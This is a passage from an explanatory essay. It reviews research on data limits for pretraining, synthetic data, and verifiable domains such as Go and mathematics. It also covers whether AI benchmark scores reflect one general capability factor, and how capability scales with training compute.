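Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how far a developer could get with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. With the usual training method, too many passes over the text or too many parameters made the models worse at predicting new text, because they memorised the training text. The lowest loss with this method was 3.75. To discourage memorisation, the team then penalised large parameter values up to 30 times as heavily as usual. With this change, larger models were always better, and the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately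 trained models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17, for infinitely many infinitely large models.

The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that limit. Without any extrapolation, the team's best real system, an average of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the usual method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. These gains from computation alone are large but limited. From its curves, the team estimates that the loss with unlimited text would be about 1.9, so even unlimited computation would close only about a third of the gap between a loss of 3.75 and that level.

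The curves suggest that larger datasets would bring a similar gain, though the team tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens. If so, a one-off fivefold saving in data would meet developers' growing demand for only a little over two years. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used for this kind of training grows fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by 3 percent. According to the Chinchilla results, model size and data should increase in equal proportion, so four times the compute requires twice the data.

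In one of the experiments, a model with 300 million parameters generated new text, and the team trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original text. The second model did better than the first. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the original text contained more information than the first model had learned from it.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) estimates the value of repeated or paraphrased text for training. It replaces D in the Chinchilla formula with D + ηD′, where D′ is the amount of recycled text and η, between 0 and 1, is the value of a recycled token relative to a fresh one. As D′ grows, η falls, and the total value of the recycled text levels off. Under the fitted constants, a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens of fresh text per parameter can gain the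 equivalent of about four times its original data from endless repetition. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the gain is only about 0.6 times the original data. The Chinchilla estimate is a bold extrapolation, because the largest model in the study had 600 million parameters.

Rewriting may work better than these estimates suggest. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, trained a model on 5 billion tokens and had it rewrite its own training documents as tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations, and questions with answers. A new model of the same size, trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites, did better than any model they trained on the originals alone. This held at all four sizes they tried, up to 3 billion parameters. The rewriting model did receive a little outside information, since it first learned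 the task from 1,000 examples by a stronger model, totaling only 7 million tokens.

Qin and colleagues predicted that paraphrases would stop helping models with more than 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues found that they still improved a model with 22 billion. But those paraphrases came from a different model, whose training had included high-quality code and mathematics. The error fell by 37 percent on programming languages and by only 1 percent on Wikipedia text. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from information that the other model had added.

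### Where the corrections come from

These experiments concern text that people wrote about the world, but in some domains a computer can produce everything it needs to learn from. In the board game Go, the rules determine who has won any finished game, so a program can play against itself and learn which moves win. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from a large collection of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone and, as Yudkowsky recounts in the MIRI reply to Chollet, reached a level far above any human in three days. The data-processing inequality was no obstacle because the rules already determine the best move in every position, so finding it takes only computation.

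Mathematics is similar, except that the correction comes from a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of an argument. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the forum author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

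Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the AI systems behind these results had learned from centuries of human mathematics. Mowshowitz also reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. But nobody had to measure anything to get from the existing literature to the new theorems. In mathematics, then, computation can produce knowledge that people had failed to reach for more than 150 years.

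A proof cannot show that its assumptions describe the real world. Euclid's axioms, for example, imply that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. Only measurements can show whether those axioms hold in real space, and near heavy bodies such as the Sun they are slightly off.

Medical researchers learn from patients whether a drug works, and that takes time. Suppose a new drug might lower the share of patients who die within a year from 10 to 8 percent. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 3,200 patients in each of two groups, and they would have to wait a year. A more intelligent system might propose a better drug, but it would still need some kind of trial to find out whether it was right. Managers have even less evidence, because a company that raises its prices can see how its customers react but can't repeat the same year with the old prices.

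Better thinking can still reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 blood samples contains a virus. A laboratory that tests them one by one may need 1,023 tests. If it mixes some blood from half the samples, tests the mixture and keeps halving the group that must contain the virus, it needs only ten. No method can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten tests. Identifying one sample among 1,024 takes ten bits of information, and each test provides at most one bit because it has only two possible results.

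Simulations can replace some experiments when scientists know the underlying laws. Finzi and colleagues note that if a large computer could simulate the processes behind natural data precisely enough, it could generate all such data. In principle this applies to the human body too, but nobody can measure a patient's full starting state, and simulating every molecule would take more computation than anyone has.

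Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, report a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. The survey records opinions and its results are mixed, but a growing backlog is what we would expect if computation speeds up ideas more than experiments.

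### How much intelligence lies in culture

In a 2017 essay, Chollet took the dependence on outside information much further, arguing that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in books, tools, mathematics, science and other people. Children who grow up in the wild without human company, he wrote, become "effectively animals" and can never fully learn language or human behaviour. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He concluded that people's surroundings limit their intelligence more than their brains do, and that a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably achieve no more than a clever person does. Otherwise, he reasoned, people with extremely high IQs would already have extraordinary power.

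Yudkowsky replied that the wild children show only that human brains need culture to develop. The visual cortex also fails to develop properly without light, but that does not mean the ability to see is stored in the light. Children reliably saw light and grew up among people, so natural selection did not favor brains that could develop without either. Chollet himself called the evidence on such children relatively scarce, and severe neglect could also have harmed them in other ways.

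Yudkowsky pointed out that people with high IQs have brains of nearly the same size, speed and design as everyone else's. The differences between people are therefore a poor guide to what a much larger or faster mind could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee would be a poor guide to what humans can do. He added that a mind could need some experience without needing a lot of it or taking decades to acquire it.

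Yudkowsky's main example was Go. Human players had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, through game records and the teaching of masters. No one could have reinvented it alone, but AlphaGo Zero did so in three days. Yudkowsky saw no reason why a more general system could not overtake human methods of reasoning and science in the same way, since civilisation had also taught itself "by a certain sort of self-play".

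This is a good reply to the claim that no single system can outdo a whole culture, but it is weaker as an argument about science, because civilisation learned from more than self-play. Farmers learned from failed harvests and doctors from patients who died, and no rulebook contained those results in advance. A machine that started from nothing would have to collect such information again.

But much of human culture is in writing, and a computer can read far more of it than any person could. If intelligence lies largely in culture, as Chollet argued, then a system that has absorbed most of the written record may have acquired a large part of intelligence. His argument would then apply mainly where progress requires knowledge that nobody has written down.

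LeCun thinks this unwritten part is enormous. In *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022), he and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it trained until the end of the universe. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun estimated that a large language model had trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, while a four-year-old's eyes had already sent about 10¹⁵ bytes to the brain, 50 times as much. These are quantities of raw data, however, and much of the visual data is repetitive because consecutive moments of vision are mostly alike. People blind from birth also grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else, though they can still touch, hear and act on things.

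Models that learned mainly from text have since proved famous theorems and learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need, which is hard to reconcile with the strong version of LeCun's claim. These successes do not test the claim cleanly, because developers now also train leading models on images and on problems with automatic checking. Success in both tasks can also be checked, with a proof checker or against the rules of the game. These results are much weaker evidence about skills such as nursing or plumbing, which people learn largely by doing and which few have fully put into words.

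## Whether AI capability is one general quantity

The argument that more computation produces more general intelligence assumes that general intelligence is a quantity that systems have more or less of. If that is true of AI, models that are better at mathematics should usually also be better at programming, law and reading images. Test results for hundreds of models show that they usually are. These results support the assumption only if the scores rise together because of something the skills share, rather than because developers improve many separate skills at once.

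### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in almost every collection of mental tests. They call whatever the tests have in common the general factor, or *g*.

Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden variables, called factors, that could produce the correlations between tests. Suppose mathematics and physics scores correlate at 0.72, mathematics and vocabulary at 0.63, and physics and vocabulary at 0.56. One factor can reproduce all three correlations if it correlates with mathematics at 0.9, physics at 0.8 and vocabulary at 0.7. These last three figures are called loadings, and multiplying the loadings of two tests gives the correlation between them, such as 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for mathematics and physics. The square of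 a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, which is 81 percent for mathematics and 49 percent for vocabulary.

A fourth test can show that one factor is not enough. If essay writing has a loading of 0.6, it should correlate with vocabulary at 0.42. If the measured correlation is 0.70, the two tests share something that mathematics and physics lack, and the analyst may add a verbal factor. To avoid adding factors that are only noise, analysts often keep a factor only if it is larger than those found in a same-sized table of random numbers.

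The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a common factor need not be a common cause. Imagine 100 unrelated skills, and tests that each draw on a random 50 of them. Any two tests share about 25 skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis would produce one general factor with a loading of about 0.7 on every test, even though none of the skills is general.

### One score for 179 models

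AI researchers have a practical reason to want a single number. Models soon get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, and new benchmarks are too hard for old models, so few tests can compare models several years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that overlap with both. The formula is:

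score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is the slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 1, the formula predicts scores of 40 and 66 percent. With a slope of 4, it predicts 17 and 93 percent.

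A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The formula assumes that one number is enough to describe each model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is "of course not the case", but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work.

The formula accounted for an average of 71 percent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate how well it predicts, because the same scores were used to fit it. A tougher test used METR's time horizons, which played no part in fitting the formula. The team fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 percent of the models and tested it on the rest. The capability score accounted for 85 percent of the variation,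 compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks with enough data. However, time horizons and capability scores both rise from year to year, so they would correlate to some extent even if they had little else in common.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on images.

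The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used capability score, uses this method. Epoch AI sets its units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and refits the whole index as results come in. It also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and computer security. A model with an overall index of 155 might perform on mathematics tests like a typical model with an index of 160. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its field.

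### Order and distance

An index like this can rank models without measuring how far apart they are. Its designers intend a rise from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but whether it is depends on the shape of the curve they chose. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the problem to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in cleverness as one from 85 to 100.

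The choice of benchmarks also affects the distances between models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fitted a similar scale to 782 models to study how fast the price of a given level of capability was falling. Six of the ten benchmarks that linked older models to newer ones behaved differently for different generations, possibly because some models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six hardly changed the order of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it cut the estimated effect of rising capability on prices by about half under two of three methods of handling measurement error.

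The premise that AI systems have more or less of some general quantity is better supported than the premise that computation raises that quantity by enough to matter, because the second premise depends on how far apart systems are as well as how they rank.

### What the single score leaves out

Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by Epoch AI, uses the data behind the index to examine what remains beyond the shared dimension. Burnham used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component captured about half of the variation. The benchmarks that weighed most in it ranged from graduate-level science questions to computer games, and all had positive weights of similar size, so this component looks like general capability.

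The second component had borderline statistical significance. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham did not see what these had in common until a colleague told him, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham named it "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's priorities.

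The result is slightly weaker because Burnham filled in missing scores with scores from similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are. The profile also did not last. Understanding AI reported that a year later Levent Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, so the weakness belonged to particular models and was not a fixed limit.

### Newer models are better at almost everything

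AI models' scores on different tests can rise together even if each improvement affects only one skill. A new model is often larger than its predecessor, and its developer has usually also added more text, code, mathematics problems and images to its training data. Shoe size and vocabulary similarly correlate across children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of similar ages, but AI leaderboards mix models from different years.

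Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove this effect. The main analysis used leaderboard data from July 2026 and covered 96 configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting for how much it reasons. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5 percent of the common variance, which is the variation the benchmarks share. Scores on this factor rose with release date, which explained about half of the differences between models.

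Zhu then estimated how much each benchmark's scores rose with release date, subtracted that trend and repeated the analysis on what was left. The first factor's share fell to 59.6 percent. The general factor seems to survive the adjustment, but how much of it survives is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for the change runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. With only one configuration per model, the share started higher, at 90.2 percent, and fell by 24.1 points.

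The adjustment also removes real progress along with the trend, since a genuine increase in general ability from one year to the next would look the same as many separate improvements. And it doesn't remove differences between models released at the same time. If a developer releases a large model and a small one on the same day, the large one will probably do better on most tests.

Four of the benchmarks imitated paid work, such as customer service and writing professional documents. They did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. A simple average of the other eleven benchmarks predicted 77 percent of the variation in scores on these four, and three factors predicted 81 percent. The three factors did slightly better with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but worse than the average with methods based on decision trees. One number therefore contains most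 of the information in such a leaderboard, but probably not all of it.

### One factor or several

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared competing accounts using more than 4,000 open models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They measured how badly each account reproduced the correlations between questions and how well it predicted answers they had held back. A prediction score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

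| Account of the scores | Misfit to correlations (lower is better) | Prediction of held-back answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One general ability that acts through six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six abilities that correlate with one another | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| One general ability plus six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
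| One general ability plus six specific ones that correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the account with one general ability and six unrelated specific ones because it fits the correlations well, predicts well, and is easier to interpret than its rivals. The most flexible account fits the correlations slightly better but predicts much worse, which suggests it has fitted noise in the data. The account with only six unrelated abilities predicts as well as the preferred one but cannot explain why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

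None of the six accounts fully explained how closely questions from different benchmarks were related. Flexible accounts still fitted the data well when the researchers randomly shuffled questions between benchmarks, so a benchmark's name doesn't reliably show which ability its questions test.

The general factor rose strongly and consistently with the number of parameters. Most specific factors barely changed with size, apart from the one for broad knowledge. For example, larger models did better on difficult science questions almost entirely because of the general factor. This fits the claim that scaling up raises something general, but the data come from a leaderboard rather than an experiment, and larger models often differ in other ways too. Many of the 4,000 models are modified copies of a few originals, though the researchers tried to correct for this.

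A general factor in AI capability does not guarantee a reliable ranking of the top models. When researchers separated this factor from the other influences on the scores, only one model from the original top 1 percent stayed there, though about 90 percent of that group remained in the top 10 percent.

Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. Zhu cites work that found three factors in 29 models on 27 tasks, eight in 60 models on 44 benchmarks, and a general factor in 591 models on 12 tests. The results differ partly because the studies used different rules for when to stop adding factors. The *ADELE technical blog* points to a deeper problem, that the tests have to cover most of the relevant aspects of intelligence. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such a collection for people, and machines may need a different one. Zhu's main analysis, for instance, left out the leaderboard's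 only benchmark with images because too few models had taken it. Burnham found that models diverge from the general trend in vision, among other areas, so a broader collection might have produced a smaller general factor.

### The case for strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think that no collection of tests can rank all minds in a single order. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, and call it more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. Turning this into one number requires dividing the possible tasks into types and deciding how much each type counts, and they see no way to do this that isn't arbitrary. A system that scores 3.56 under one reasonable scheme will get a very different score under another equally reasonable one.

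For example, suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in vision, while system B scores 60 and 70. Both average 65 if the subjects count equally. A leads by 73 to 63 if mathematics counts double, and B leads by 67 to 57 if vision does.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", with a mix of superhuman abilities and surprising failures not found in humans. An image-recognition program, for example, may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after changes to the picture that no person would notice. They compare this to optical illusions, which don't show that people are unintelligent. They also reject inferring that a machine is generally intelligent from a high IQ score. Such a score is evidence of a person's wider abilities only because the two correlate in humans, and the correlation may not hold in a machine.

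The argument that intelligence has no linear ordering bears directly on fast takeoff, because a graph of intelligence rising exponentially needs such an ordering on its vertical axis. Without one, "human level" would also be hard to locate, since a machine could become far better than people at most intellectual work while remaining worse at some of it, and never go through a stage where it resembled a person.

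The choice of weights matters only when each system is better at something. A system that scored 95 in mathematics and 75 in vision would beat both A and B under every weighting. New models often beat their predecessors at nearly everything, though Claude Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on one of the private puzzle games in the Witness tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that a single scale loses much information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. On most leaderboards, abilities correlate strongly. So the case against a single ranking is strongest when comparing humans with machines, and weaker when comparing successive models.

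### Where leading models are still weak

Leaderboards may make models look more evenly capable than they are, because they mostly contain tasks that developers care about and can score easily. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge the quality of proposals for AI safety research, a skill that is hard to score.

A Claude model wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the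 best at general computer work. Sarah Wang (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026) reran the test in November on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

Of the five models, only Fable 5 improved with more computation in both versions of the test. Its score rose from 48 percent at its lowest reasoning setting to 60 percent at its highest.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and the correct answer is one expert's opinion. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. Some of the failures also occurred because models tended to favour the proposal that best answered the question it had been written for, contrary to their instructions. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy on 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points.

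Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found the opposite result for a related skill, designing a series of experiments on problems typical of advanced AI research. The model chose each experiment, a separate program carried it out, and the model used the results to choose the next one. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Both tests are meant to measure research taste, yet models beat experts in TasteVal and were close to guessing in TASTE. One likely reason is that a bad idea in TasteVal produces a bad result that the model can learn from, while in TASTE the model has only its own judgement. The leading model in TasteVal, Opus 5.5, is also newer than the leading model in TASTE, Opus 5.

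GPT-6 Astra shows the same unevenness within one model. Using OpenAI's software, it learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people. Before the test's launch, ARC Prize had predicted that machines would continue to lag behind humans in this kind of efficiency. But on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a set of 522 questions about pictures and videos, the same model scored 53.6 percent and people scored 93.1 percent. The questions include whether a car will fit through a gap and who in a room has the unspoken authority. According to the news report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), the test's developers traced 94 percent of the errors to visual cues that the models had missed and only 5 percent to faulty reasoning. Longer reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy and did not improve it, since the extra computation could not make up for the missed cues.

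Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. This is one reviewer's judgement from everyday use, but it fits the measured results.

### Does improving one skill improve others?

All the factor studies compare different models, but a takeoff argument also depends on what happens to a model's other skills when training improves one of them. Skills can be correlated across models even if improving one does not improve the others. Similarly, houses with large kitchens tend to have more bathrooms because wealthier buyers pay for both, but enlarging a kitchen does not add a bathroom.

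Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on very different tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, every skill needs separate work, but developers work on all the skills at once because customers want models that can do many things.

The history of AI supports both views. AlphaGo played superhuman Go and could do nothing else. A few years later, language models that had only learned to predict ordinary web text began to beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent view because Claude models became excellent at programming without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training material for individual industries, which would be wasteful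 if skill in one field carried over freely to the rest. But developers might also spend this way because skills do transfer, but incompletely.

A controlled experiment can test whether capability is one general quantity. A researcher trains one copy of a model on mathematics and another on the same amount of ordinary text, then tests both in subjects unrelated to mathematics. This controls for differences in size, release date and budget, which a leaderboard cannot do. The next table uses invented numbers to show three possible results for a model that would otherwise score 40 percent in every subject.

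| Result of training on mathematics | Mathematics | Law | Vision | Meaning for the premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad transfer | 60% | 52% | 49% | Training in one domain raises a general ability |
| No transfer | 60% | 40% | 40% | Training raises one skill, and an average score rises only because it includes that skill |
| Interference | 60% | 36% | 33% | Skills compete, and a gain in one costs something in others |

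Improvement in one subject after training on another is weak evidence of general capability unless the two subjects have little in common. Better physics scores after training on mathematics would be unsurprising, because physics problems contain mathematics.

Leaderboard data offer weaker evidence on the same point. Hardy and colleagues estimated how different kinds of training related to each factor, controlling for model size and submitter. Models trained to follow instructions did far better on the instruction-following benchmark, scoring 1.82 units higher on its specific factor. They scored 0.22 units lower on the general factor and 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to a test of reasoning about long stories, although the last estimate was much less stable. This looks more like a narrow gain with some interference than broad transfer. But developers chose which models to train this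 way, so the models may have differed in other respects. Following precise instructions may also be an unusually narrow skill. Training on mathematics or programming could transfer better, because both reward working in steps and checking the result.

If training in one field improves a model's performance in many others, developers can train models where computers can easily check answers, as in mathematics and programming, and expect improvement in fields where checking is slow or expensive. More computation would then produce more general intelligence in the sense that the argument for fast takeoff requires. Automated AI research would also be more likely to produce rapid progress in other fields.

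If there is little transfer, models can still become more capable in every area. Burnham doubts that there is any limit in principle to training models on everything, provided developers have the data and enough computation to use it. But developers would have to improve each skill separately, so raising a hundred skills that share nothing would cost about a hundred times as much as raising one. A single capability score could still rise smoothly, because benchmarks mostly cover the skills that developers have paid to improve.

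## What more training computation has bought

Researchers can measure how much models improve with more training computation, regardless of whether training raises one general ability or many separate ones. The first large set of measurements used loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token.

### The 2020 scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When they divided the compute in the best way between a larger model and longer training, the loss followed a simple formula:

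L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends partly on how the software splits text into tokens. The relationship held over eight orders of magnitude. The design of the network mattered much less than its size. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. The models also improved on kinds of text they had not trained on. They did worse there than on web text, but by a roughly constant amount, so most of the improvement carried over.

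Because the exponent is only 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰).

The formula has no floor, although Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve would have to flatten before it reached zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives a common form that includes one, as the Chinchilla law does:

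L = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

L∞ is the floor, and the rest is the reducible loss, which more compute can remove. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants for the Chinchilla law, the exponent for compute is 0.3478 × 0.3658 / (0.3478 + 0.3658), or about 0.18, if developers increase model size and data in the best proportion. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 50 times the compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of 0.093 on much smaller models and different data, at which halving it would take about 1,700 times the compute. The famous factor of a million applies to the whole loss, including the floor, which no model can remove.

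### The scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord asks how such poor returns could have produced such striking progress. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Under the 2020 law, the compute needed rises with the 20th power of accuracy, the data with the 11th and the number of parameters with the 13th. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow that steeply.

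Yet people noticed a clear leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each new model used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. By the 2020 formula, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by only 19 percent.

Ord argues that progress was impressive per year but not per unit of compute. Developers quadrupled their compute every year, which he counts as a cost, however remarkable the logistics. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, were excited by the scaling laws because a large company could afford to spend thousands of times more than anyone had spent on an AI experiment, and because the possible benefits would justify it. Ord adds that income may rise much faster than technical measures of quality. If income rises faster than spending, each developer has a reason to invest as much as it can.

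Part of the paradox comes from how Ord defines accuracy. Loss is a logarithm, so a loss of 6 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20. The same million-fold increase in compute, by cutting loss from 6 to 3, doubles accuracy by Ord's definition but multiplies the typical probability by about 20.

Loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with intelligence. Suppose a page of 1,000 tokens contains the line "17 × 24 = 408". A model that cannot multiply might give the answer a probability of 1 percent, while a model that can multiply might give it 99 percent. If they predict the rest of the page equally well, their losses differ by less than 0.005. A tiny improvement in loss can therefore reflect a new skill or better guesses about punctuation. Researchers have to test what the models can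 do to find out which.

### From loss to capability

Ho and colleagues also measured how their capability score changes with training compute. They fitted this formula:

C = k · ln(F) + b

C now stands for the capability score and F for training compute in FLOP. The constant b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data, and k is the return to compute. Newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models that Meta had trained in several sizes with the same methods. They found that k was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, averaging 0.168. At that average, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 points. With unchanged methods, a developer would need about 500 times the compute to gain the 1.05 points that separate GPT-4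 from GPT-5.

The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would add 0.27 points a year at the average value of k, or roughly half of the progress. Ho and colleagues credit algorithms with about 0.3 points a year, which means that reaching a given score takes about one-sixth as much compute as it did the year before. This estimate is very uncertain. Across the three families, the annual reduction in compute ranges from none to 50-fold, because a lower k means that more of the progress is attributed to algorithms.

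Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. Reasoning models use more inference compute on each answer, so training does not explain all of the gain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated, but those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

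### Compute at the frontier and below it

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. It separated the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2 (a rise of 0.79 in log-odds). That would raise a score of 20 percent to about 36 percent, 50 percent to about 69, and 90 percent to about 95.

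Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models but only 32 percent of the differences in performance among all 809 models. The share is higher for the best models because their compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, far more than any improvement in technique could match. Technique matters much more among ordinary models. Even within one company, and after allowing for release dates, models near the top of the efficiency range turned compute into test results about 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. Among major developers, the least compute needed to reach a modest score of 15 percent fell by a factor of 50.

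These comparisons cover models that companies chose to build, so they do not prove that compute caused the gains. The best model in the last period they cover was GPT-4.5, a very large model without built-in reasoning, whereas Ho and colleagues report that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, which leaves out most of the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. The share that compute explains at the frontier may have fallen since then.

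Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use post-training to make it follow instructions or solve problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well models can perform after post-training, given the compute used in their initial training. Zhang and colleagues collected scores for about 7,000 versions of models on six benchmarks. For each level of initial training compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2 percent of post-trained versions exceed.

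Among raw models, a larger one often scored below a smaller one. The best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with the logarithm of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated best scores were 83 percent for following instructions, 54 percent for hard mathematics problems and 42 percent for graduate-level science questions. On four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to older models also described newer ones well. In mathematics, the attainable score at a given level of compute kept rising.

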